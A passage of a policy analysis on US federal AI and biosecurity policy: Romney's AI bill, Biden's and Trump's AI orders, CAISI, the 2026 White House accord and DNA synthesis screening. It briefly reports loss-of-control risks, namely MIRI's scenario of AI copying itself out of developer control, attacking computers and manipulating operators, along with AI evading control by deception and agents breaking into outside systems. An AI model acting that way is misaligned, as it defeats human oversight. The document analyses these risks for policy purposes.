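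The word "terrorists" also appears in the bill's findings, alongside hostile governments. When the senators introduced the bill, Romney said, "We must safeguard this advanced technology from terrorists and adversaries", and Hassan warned of misuse by "terrorists or criminal organizations". The other three sponsors were less specific, with Reed and Moran speaking of adversaries and King of bad actors. The bill's title refers to American dominance, which suggests competition with China. The sponsors were therefore appealing to national security in general, not only to counterterrorism.

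Some of the remedies also came from national security policy. Banks already check their customers' identities, partly to stop the financing of terrorism, and the bill would have extended these checks to sales of chips and computing power. The sponsors compared the review of new models to the work of CFIUS, the federal committee that examines foreign investments for threats to national security. Like the laboratory register of 2002, the bill would have let the government find out who held something dangerous before anyone misused it.

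### Loss of control and the case for a narrow scope

The senators asked for comments on the framework by 17 May 2024, and that day the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of highly capable AI, sent a letter to Romney's office. MIRI (2024), in *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, called the proposal "an excellent first step" but objected that it covered only misuse. An AI system might cause a catastrophe even if everyone using it meant well, for example by attacking other computers to gain resources, copying itself out of the developer's control or manipulating its operators.

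MIRI wanted the law to require tests, during training as well as before release, for whether a system would act against its developers. Such a system could do harm inside the company before anyone outside has used it, whereas a terrorist needs access to a model, so a check before release may be enough to stop one.

The December bill did not adopt this recommendation. It barred the office from requiring tests for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and its definition of deployment left out a company's internal use of its own model. A required test might still have caught part of the danger, because a model's ability to break into protected computers would matter whether a user or the model itself initiated the break-in. But the office could not have made a company test whether its model deceived people or tried to escape. The bill provided only for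 a study of such risks every two years, and the first could have come as late as three years after enactment.

The bill only partly addressed MIRI's other comments. According to MIRI, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train could be matched two years later by one trained with an eighth as many, which the law would not cover. MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to change the threshold quickly. The bill would have required the Commerce Department to recommend changes at least every two years, but Congress would have had to pass them. MIRI also asked for outside audits because it thought companies should not evaluate their own models. Under the bill, companies would have done their own testing, and the government could have checked the results.

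There is still a good case for starting with weapons. A government can ask biologists whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, whereas MIRI itself accepted that tests for autonomous behaviour are much harder and need more research. A narrow law also regulates less of AI. Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, urged senators in November 2023 to require tests and audits of models with serious potential for biological misuse. He argued that his recommendations would reduce the danger while letting scientists pursue the benefits of AI.

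At the July hearing, Amodei gave another argument for beginning with weapons. He said that if the government started by testing "for only one thing", it could later test for a much wider range of concerns. He saw the nearer risks as practice for the more distant ones. This is a strong argument for the April framework, whose requirements were expected to change over time, but a weaker one for the December bill, because the new office could not have required any other tests without another act of Congress.

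The limit may have been necessary to win support. Industry had good reason to want it, since an office that could test for anything might eventually test for bias or political slant, and Republicans might have objected for the same reason. That would not explain why the proposals left out loss of control over AI, which raises few questions about fairness or speech. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* covers both loss of control and weapons, though a company's policy paper does not have to win votes in the Senate. The four senators may have found terrorism a more believable threat than AI that disobeys people.

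### What the proposals prove

None of these proposals became law, so they are better evidence of what some senators were willing to sponsor than of what the Senate would have accepted. The December bill was far stronger evidence than the 2023 bills because its requirements went further. Two Republicans, Romney and Moran, went beyond supporting studies and were prepared to give a federal office power over private companies' products, with prison for those who defied it.

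The bill advanced no further than the others. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) lists no action after its introduction. Five of the 100 senators sponsored it. That Congress ended fifteen days after the bill was introduced, so the lack of a vote does not show that other senators opposed it. But the sponsors also took little risk by signing, because they never had to defend the text in committee and Romney was about to retire.

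The sponsors seem to have understood this. Romney hoped the bill would be "a starting point for discussion" for Congress and the incoming Trump administration. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it a "bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress" in ARI's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. In 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal, who had not sponsored Romney's bill, introduced their own bill on advanced AI.

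The proposals are also not enough to establish that the focus on weapons brought the parties together. Hawley and Blumenthal had cooperated on a bill about lawsuits against AI companies that did not concern mass-casualty weapons. A better test would be to offer the same Republicans two bills with equal duties and penalties, one limited to weapons and the other also covering bias. Romney and Moran signed a proposal limited to weapons, but no one in the group offered them one that also covered bias.

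## What the Trump administration kept and removed from Biden's AI policy

Romney and his cosponsors kept bias, disinformation and jobs out of their proposals on mass-casualty weapons, whereas President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered all of these subjects. Although Donald Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, his administration kept voluntary testing for biological weapons. It dropped Biden's reporting requirements for AI companies and reversed much of his policy on discrimination and misinformation.

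### What Biden's order contained

In the first paragraph of Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), Biden warned that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation. He wrote that it could also displace workers, stifle competition and endanger national security.

*Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, shows that biological weapons come up repeatedly in the order, in the sections on testing AI models, reports from companies and security reviews of federal data. The order also dealt with DNA synthesis. It defined "dual-use foundation models" as large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, and gave three examples of such a threat: making it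 substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deceiving people. Romney's bill later left loss of control out of its compulsory tests.

The strictest provision relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies developing the models it covered had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the finished models from theft, and how the models performed in red-teaming. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

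Models trained on biological sequences usually need far less computing power than chatbots, so a single threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have missed them. A data centre just big enough to fall under the order's separate reporting rule for computing clusters could reach the lower threshold of 10²³ operations in about 17 minutes, compared with twelve days for 10²⁶.

This reporting duty was enforceable, but the order gave the Commerce Department no power to block a model, however alarming the report. Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, a company had to disclose only the biological tests it had already chosen to run. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

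On civil rights, Biden wrote that his administration would not tolerate AI that disadvantaged people who already lacked equal opportunity, citing hiring, housing and healthcare as examples. He linked this to an earlier order on racial equity. For workers, he promised job training and a say in how employers used AI, including through collective bargaining. His AI order did less about misinformation. He promised to help develop labels for AI-generated content, and the order required companies to report any tests of whether a model could be used to influence events, but it did not require anyone to remove false statements.

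### Republican objections and the repeal

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel Biden's order and, in the same sentence, to ban the use of AI to censor Americans (The Washington Times, 2024). The Republican Party (2024) adopted the promise in its 8 July platform, which, according to Time, called the order dangerous because it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology.

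The first complaint could apply to the reporting duty, including its lower threshold for biological models. The second fits the civil rights sections and has little to do with pathogens. Neither the platform's sentence nor Trump's pledge mentioned biological weapons, so they don't show whether Republicans disliked those provisions or just wanted to get rid of the document that contained them.

In the R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market institute, said that Biden's large unilateral order had politicized the issue and "derailed the bipartisan momentum" for legislation. The record on weapons only partly supports him. Romney and Moran, both Republicans, proposed their framework less than six months after the order and used its 10²⁶ threshold. But Congress passed none of these proposals, and Thierer may be right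 that some Republicans became less willing to support a policy once Biden had adopted it.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order without making an exception for biology. The order is listed in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, one entry in a list of 78 orders and memoranda, according to CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces the US Code. The revocation ended the reporting requirement for biological models along with the passages on unions and racial equity.

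Three days later Trump signed a short replacement, Executive Order 14179, which called for AI free of ideological bias. It required officials to write an action plan, review what agencies had done under Biden's order, and undo anything that conflicted with the new policy. Fortune (2025) reported that Eric Gastfriend, executive director of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the replacement "a placeholder" and said agencies had already frozen their work on Biden's AI policies.

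### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

Shortly after Biden's order, the Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute tested companies' models with their consent. It survived the order's repeal, and on 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (Commerce Department, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

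The Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept biological weapons in its work. Lutnick told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The center would also study foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems and oppose "burdensome" regulation of American companies abroad. The list did not include bias against particular groups or loss of control over AI.

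The word "demonstrable" suggests that officials selected risks they could test for. A biologist can check whether a model's answer would help someone make a toxin, while critics of loss-of-control research often call that danger speculative. But officials had not proved the biological risk either, since nobody had demonstrated that AI could bring about a biological attack.

Lutnick also complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", CIO Dive reported, and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. This was an odd criticism of the institute, which had no authority to regulate anyone. In MacKenzie's announcement, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, however, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change as continuing the institute's "core mission" with support from both parties. That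 is the better reading for biological testing, because the center kept examining models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

### The AI Action Plan and "woke AI"

The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. It recommends more than 90 actions on innovation, infrastructure and international affairs, according to Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*. In the introduction, three senior officials wrote that the AI race was "America's to win", according to a copy of the plan on a personal site. But the plan also has a section headed "Invest in Biosecurity", which accepts the central claim of the bioterrorism argument, that AI could give malicious people new ways to make dangerous pathogens.

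The section makes three recommendations. Institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and the government would enforce this requirement instead of relying on suppliers' assurances. Suppliers would get a way to share information about suspicious customers. CAISI would work with security agencies and researchers to build and update tests of AI models for national security risks. Elsewhere, the plan has CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models, in partnership with their developers, for risks involving chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

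The plan would impose requirements on scientists and DNA suppliers but only invite AI developers to cooperate, because it places the danger at the point when someone orders the DNA. If that is the crucial moment, the government can guard against AI-assisted bioterrorism without regulating AI.

The plan contradicts Biden's order on social harms. It directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, which Biden had cited as a foundation for his civil rights policy. The framework is voluntary, so removing these references doesn't relieve any company of a legal duty, but it does withdraw official encouragement to look for such problems.

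On the day of the plan's release, Trump also signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the order, agencies may buy a language model only if it meets two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to give accurate answers and admit uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" forbids developers from building in partisan or ideological judgments. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI, for instance when an image generator changes the race or sex of historical figures. New contracts must let an agency charge the supplier for removing the system if the agency cancels because the supplier broke the rules.

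Both presidents therefore acted against bias in AI, but meant nearly opposite things by it. Biden worried that a hiring program would reproduce existing discrimination, while Trump worried that developers' efforts to prevent such discrimination would distort a model's answers. The same adjustment could satisfy one president and offend the other, which made AI bias what political scientists call a position issue. The policy on pathogens did not become one, because both administrations wanted models tested for the same thing.

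The "woke AI" order also shows that the Trump administration was willing to put conditions on AI companies. Under the order, a supplier could lose federal business if its model was politically slanted. The administration presented this as a customer's choice, distinct from regulating the private market. It could have made biological safety tests a condition of the same contracts, but the order does not include them, so a supplier whose model helped a user with anthrax would not have violated it.

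Trump raised biological weapons again in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 23 September 2025. He blamed "reckless experiments overseas" for the COVID-19 pandemic. He also said the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The treaty has never had inspectors, partly because the George W. Bush administration rejected a draft inspection agreement in 2001. Trump did not explain how the AI system would work. It would presumably have to distinguish weapons programmes from vaccine programmes, which is hard because they use much of the same equipment.

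The speech is good evidence that Trump considered biological weapons a serious danger, but only weak evidence that he wanted safeguards on AI. He focused on governments and their laboratories, and he proposed AI as the remedy. Treaty inspections would not have covered a terrorist using a chatbot.

The table compares the two administrations' policies at the end of 2025.

| Subject | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump administration, 2025 | Result |
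|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for biological risk | Government guidance and tools for testing | CAISI tests models with developers' consent | Kept |
| Reports on powerful models | Compulsory above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological models | No equivalent | Removed |
| DNA synthesis | Screening linked to federal research money | The same link, with a call for enforcement | Kept in principle |
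| Loss of control | Part of the definition of a dangerous model | Research on controlling AI, but no place in CAISI's stated mandate | Changed |
| Discrimination | Standards to protect civil rights | Plan to delete diversity from NIST's framework; neutrality rule for federal suppliers | Reversed |
| Misinformation | A named harm; labels for AI content | Plan to delete it from NIST's framework | Removed |
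| Workers | Training, job quality and collective bargaining | Training and research on the labour market | Changed |

The Trump administration kept more of Biden's policy on jobs than one would expect from the usual contrast between bioterrorism and other AI harms. The Action Plan promised a "worker-first" agenda and recommended retraining for people displaced by AI, but dropped Biden's emphasis on unions. Similarly, in the survey of local officials, retraining divided the parties much less than other economic remedies did.

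### CAISI's authority, money and staff

CAISI cannot make a company submit a model or delay its release. It depends on agreements that developers can end, and no act of Congress guarantees that it will continue to exist. Lutnick changed its name and priorities with a press release, and a later secretary could do the same or close it.

Congress has considered writing the AI Safety Institute into law. In April 2024, two Democratic senators, Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper, and two Republicans, Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn, introduced the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, which would have done so. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill that July, which was further than Romney's bill got, but the full Senate did not vote on it. The proposal came back in 2026 with CAISI in the institute's place. The original bill concerned voluntary standards, so it would have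 protected the institute from closure without giving it any power over developers. That limit probably made the bill easier for both parties to support.

The center's budget raises doubts about how seriously the administration took its own plan. By November 2026 the center received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. By comparison, Project BioShield in 2004 authorised an average of $560 million a year for drugs and vaccines. Buying medicines costs much more than testing software, but $10 million is very little for an office that is supposed to assess the world's most advanced AI models for risks involving several kinds of weapon.

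The center also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST to do both jobs. The center then stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. A company may well prefer a competent voluntary tester to a regulator, but the request suggests that the industry did not simply want a weak center.

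In October 2026 the White House moved to take closer control of the center. The administration planned to transfer three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. They would report to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who had helped write the Action Plan. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or bury findings on subjects such as bioweapons to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

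An office with the president's backing may find it easier to get a company's cooperation, but outsiders have less reason to trust conclusions they cannot read. The lack of published reports matters more for biology than for most subjects because testers already have good reason to keep dangerous details secret. If they also withhold the overall result, Congress cannot tell a thorough biological test from a superficial one.

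### The administration's case against binding rules

The administration argues mainly that lighter regulation helps the AI industry grow. In his June 2026 order on advanced models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump credited American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to the government's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He said removing the previous administration's constraints had brought tremendous growth and investment. Vice President JD Vance made the same case in Paris in February 2025, when he said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

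Vance also argued that when a large, established company calls for safety regulation, the government should ask whether the rule would help the public or only the company. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), likewise warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that would act as a "moat" against competitors.

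Ferguson and Trump said the government would strictly enforce existing law on AI companies, and the FTC opened an investigation into several leading developers. On this view, the government should punish companies that behave badly and leave the rest alone. Lutnick's complaint about censorship adds another reason for restraint, because an official with power over AI models might use it to control their output. In December 2025 Trump extended the argument against regulation to the states with an order aimed at their AI laws.

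The worry that mandatory testing would favor established companies is reasonable. Amodei, whose company is one of the largest developers, asked the Senate for such testing in 2023, and a small rival would find the same tests harder to afford. But limiting the tests to models trained with more than, for example, 10²⁶ operations would exempt nearly everyone except rich companies. The fear of censorship is also a much stronger objection to a general power to judge AI models than to a test limited to pathogens, and Romney's bill would have explicitly limited the government's oversight to risks from weapons and cyberattacks.

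Relying on existing law works least well for bioterrorism. A court can make a company pay after a fraud or a break-in, which may make other companies more careful. But no company could pay for a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit gives companies too little reason to prevent one. The administration accepted this logic for DNA suppliers, since its plan called for enforcement before anyone had misused an order. It didn't clearly explain why AI developers should be treated differently, except that it thought slowing them down would do the country more harm than slowing DNA suppliers.

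### Early access to new models

Trump moved a little closer to government testing of AI models in 2026, mainly because of concerns about hacking. On 2 June he signed an order inviting developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he had been expected to sign a nearly identical version in late May, but the White House abruptly postponed the event after inviting AI executives.

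The May draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners, and the signed order allowed up to 30, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Some in the industry had pushed for 14 days. Romney's bill also set a maximum review period of 90 days, but its review could have ended in a ban. Trump's order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence or approval, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

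Before Trump's AI cybersecurity order, CAISI was already evaluating frontier models ahead of their release, under agreements that began in the Biden years. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the order as the administration's first direct involvement in such evaluations, which is true of the White House but not of CAISI. The order added the National Security Agency, which would run classified benchmarks, or standard tests. Both the benchmarks and the White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), focus on cyber defence. The order addresses biological weapons mostly through CAISI. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the government may build on CAISI's existing tests, which cover biosecurity and chemical weapons.

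Concern about biological weapons remained in federal AI policy after the change of president, but cyberattacks prompted the Trump administration's most important step on testing. Officials had evidence of what AI could do in cyberattacks, and a company can be hacked without anyone dying. The government had been considering the risk of a biological attack since 2023, but that risk had not led Trump to issue a comparable order.

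After AI agents broke into outside systems that summer, officials also turned back to the risk of losing control of AI. On 16 October CAISI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that take significant actions without being told to. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the definition excludes actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking. An agent that followed a terrorist's instructions would not count either. The document therefore deals almost entirely with loss of control, which CAISI's 2025 mandate had left out, and does little about the biological misuse that the mandate named.

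By then the center had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 29 September Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official documents. The order did not require anything of private companies, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains.

### The White House accord of September 2026

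On the same day, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers of protection. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, in areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked and fix any problems. An independent outside auditor would then assess the monitoring again, and an independent committee of the board would receive reports from both the team and the auditor.

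Biden had also brokered voluntary commitments, in July and September 2023. Like Trump's accord, they covered biological and cyber risks, but they also included research on bias and discrimination, which none of the accord's four layers covers. The two administrations' other policies differ in much the same way. Trump's accord goes further on auditing by giving outside auditors access to company records, which may help them find problems that a company's own staff missed or preferred not to report.

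The auditor would report to the company's board, however, and the government has not said how it will monitor whether the companies keep their commitments, the Associated Press found in November. A board has reasons to worry about a disaster, but it also answers to shareholders who want the next model released. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement. Its text says that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". At the signing, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

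In early December, officials met the six signatories to set dates. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each would also "aim" to have its board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. These dates make the promises easier to check, at least for people the companies choose to inform, but the accord sets no penalty for missing them.

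## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The White House accord leaves AI companies to monitor their own models, while synthesis screening relies on the companies that make DNA and RNA to order. They check what each customer wants and who the customer is, and they can refuse a dangerous order. Biden and Trump both made screening a condition of federal research money. In January 2026 a Republican and a Democratic senator proposed requiring it of every company that sells synthetic DNA in the United States.

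### A safeguard that does not depend on one's view of AI

Someone who wants to build a pathogen has to obtain the genetic material, usually from a company that makes it. Screening orders works the same way whether the customer got the design from a chatbot, a specialised biological model or an old journal article, so a legislator can support it without deciding how much AI helps an attacker.

The idea of screening is also older than the debate about AI. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and private organisations then began looking for ways to prevent misuse, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. By the mid-2000s some had developed screening software that sellers could use voluntarily. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the policy's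 more recent momentum to security concerns shared by both parties, biosecurity incidents, and an industry that wants the requirement written into law.

DNA sellers and their customers pay most of the cost of screening, so a politician who thinks rules would slow AI developers down can still vote for it. This makes support for screening limited evidence of support for AI regulation, since a senator who would fine a DNA company for skipping a check may still refuse to make an AI company test a model.

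### How sellers check orders

Gammack, who runs the synthetic DNA company Ansa Biotechnologies, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that most sellers compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. The software looks for "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. If it finds one, the company investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Vaccine developers study the same pathogens as people who might misuse them, so a match doesn't prove bad intent.

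Federal guidance recommends that sellers verify everyone who will receive a sequence of concern, including the eventual user, and that all parties record each transfer, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*. (ASPR is the preparedness office of HHS, which Markey and Budd wanted to study AI.) The guidance also covers benchtop synthesizers, which are machines that print DNA. A laboratory with its own machine doesn't need to order from a company, so the guidance recommends that manufacturers check who buys the machines and build them to identify sequences of concern before printing.

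Screening is voluntary, and ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites an expert estimate that sellers do not screen 20% of synthetic DNA orders. The danger may be greater than that percentage suggests, because someone with bad intentions would look for a seller that does not screen.

### The framework of April 2024

In his AI order of October 2023, Biden called for a federal screening framework. On 1 April 2024 ten members of Congress, five from each party, urged the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to issue the framework. Akin's *Bicameral Letter Issued to OSTP Director on Establishing Biosecurity Guardrails* (2024) lists the signatories, who included Crenshaw and Markey. Trump had already promised to cancel Biden's AI order, yet five Republicans asked Biden's officials to carry out part of it. The letter is better evidence of agreement than a speech about bioterrorism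 because its signatories requested a particular policy.

OSTP released the framework on 29 April. Anyone who accepted federal money for life-sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from suppliers that followed it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers had to attest that they screened sequences and customers, reported suspicious orders to the FBI, kept records and protected their information, according to a forum summary, *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*.

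The framework used the government's buying power. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) estimated that the federal government pays for about 75% of American life-sciences research, so many suppliers had a strong commercial reason to comply. But a supplier with only private customers could ignore the framework. The government also relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they were screening.

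Federally funded buyers were due to start complying with the screening framework in April 2025. By then Trump had revoked the executive order that created it, but the framework remained in place. On 5 May he told officials to rewrite it.

### COVID-19 and gain-of-function research

Trump's May 2025 order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, was mainly about laboratory accidents rather than bioterrorism. Since 2020 scientists and politicians have argued over whether the virus that causes COVID-19 passed to people from animals or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, China. Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who later sponsored the screening bill, was one of the first American politicians to raise the possibility of a laboratory accident.

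The dispute gave Republicans a reason, unrelated to AI, to care about laboratory biology. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, had supported coronavirus work in Wuhan through the EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit. Republicans accused the agency of funding gain-of-function research, experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as easier transmission. Someone who believes that such an experiment killed millions of people will readily accept that engineered pathogens are dangerous.

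In March 2023 the House voted 419–0 for a bill from Hawley ordering the government to declassify intelligence on the Wuhan laboratory, and Biden signed it. Biden's health department suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024, after members of both parties criticised the group. The parties were more divided over blame. Many Republicans treated the laboratory explanation as close to settled and accused Anthony Fauci, who had led NIH's work on infectious diseases, of misleading Congress. Democrats more often said the evidence was inconclusive and defended Fauci. The argument was also about how much virus research to allow, since some of the experiments that alarm critics may help scientists prepare vaccines.

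Trump's order cut federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries of concern, and paused such work elsewhere until officials had written a new policy. It gave OSTP 120 days to revise the rules on high-risk research and 90 days to revise the screening framework, according to Legis1 (2026). The new framework was to include ways to enforce it. The order also asked for a strategy to extend screening beyond federally funded research, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

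Limits on gain-of-function research apply to established scientists who might have an accident, while synthesis screening is meant to catch strangers who want to cause harm. An established virology laboratory would normally pass a customer check, so screening would do little to prevent the kind of accident that many Republicans suspect happened in Wuhan. COVID-19 helps explain Republicans' interest in biosecurity, but it is a weak argument for screening in particular. By putting the research limits and screening in one order, Trump could keep a Biden policy as part of a programme that his own supporters wanted.

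### The revision arrives 15 months late

The 90 days ran out in early August 2025, shortly after the AI Action Plan repeated the call for enforceable screening. Nearly a year later, the Congressional Research Service still could not determine whether OSTP had finished either revision, Legis1 reported. The White House published a policy on high-risk research in July 2026. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote that some categories of research, including dangerous gain-of-function work, were "too risky to pursue", according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

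The screening policy followed on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it in detail. Recipients of federal life-sciences money must buy from certified suppliers. A certified supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with a system that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must not print anything that a verified screener has not authorised, except under limited conditions for offline use.

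The government will no longer rely on suppliers' own assurances that they screen orders. NIST will test suppliers and screening systems by trying to get dangerous orders past them, and HHS will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. Because one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution, universities have good reason to control what their staff buy.

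The Trump administration kept Biden's screening policy and made it stricter, but did not treat it as urgent. The new rules take full effect only in October 2027, about 29 months after Trump asked for them, and there was no obvious partisan opposition to explain the delay.

The policy also shares the framework's main weakness, since it applies only to people who take federal research money. The text encourages screening of all orders, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, found nothing in it that would bring this about. A later administration could rewrite the policy, and NIST will carry out its duties only if it has the funds.

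### The Cotton–Klobuchar bill

A law could cover sellers that have no federally funded customers. Cotton, the third-ranking Republican in the Senate, and Klobuchar proposed one in the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741; U.S. Senate, 2026). They introduced it on 29 January 2026, according to the official Senate record. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) gives the date as 4 February, but that was when Cotton issued his press release, according to *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026).

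The bill would apply to anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make them, to people in the United States, including foreign companies and resellers. The Commerce Department would have to issue regulations within a year of enactment requiring these sellers to screen orders and verify customers. The department would decide which sequences count as dangerous, with a fast procedure for adding new ones, and would have to review the regulations at least every two years.

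Sellers would also need a way to submit information about suspicious sequences without exposing customers' private data. A shared system could then detect a buyer who had split one dangerous order among several companies. Commerce would set up audits and random tests in which people posing as customers try to buy something they shouldn't. A seller that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before losing its certification.

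The Attorney General could sue individual violators for up to $500,000 and organisations for up to $750,000. These penalties are much milder than the prison terms and daily fines in Romney's AI bill. To limit the burden on ordinary research, S. 3741 would allow faster reviews for universities and other institutions with a good record, and would not require a customer check for harmless sequences.

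A separate part of the bill would give OSTP 90 days to assess all federal biosecurity and biosafety oversight and plan improvements, then another 90 days to report to Congress and start carrying out the plan. Evans and colleagues, of the Federation of American Scientists, welcomed the review but called the first deadline "ambitious". They noted that the government had rarely evaluated the rules it wrote after the anthrax attacks, and that some of those rules would not have prevented the incidents that prompted them.

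The bill never mentions artificial intelligence. It refers only to the growing "ability to design novel nucleic acid sequences", and it would place no duty on AI developers.

| | Framework, April 2024 | Policy, November 2026 | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Buyers with federal life-sciences funding | The same | All sellers to people in the United States, and buyers with federal funds |
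| Proof of screening | Mainly the supplier's own statement | Screening systems verified by NIST | Audits and random tests |
| Main penalty | Trump ordered officials to add enforcement | Loss of funding, for up to five years | Court orders and damages of up to $750,000 |
| Position in early December 2026 | Replaced | Taking effect in stages until October 2027 | Not enacted |

### What happened to the bills in Congress

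S. 3741 went to the Senate Commerce Committee. In April 2026 Klobuchar was still its only cosponsor, according to AIP's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), so it had fewer Senate sponsors than Romney's bill. The text also shows signs of haste, since its section on lawsuits refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that does not exist. A committee would normally correct such a mistake.

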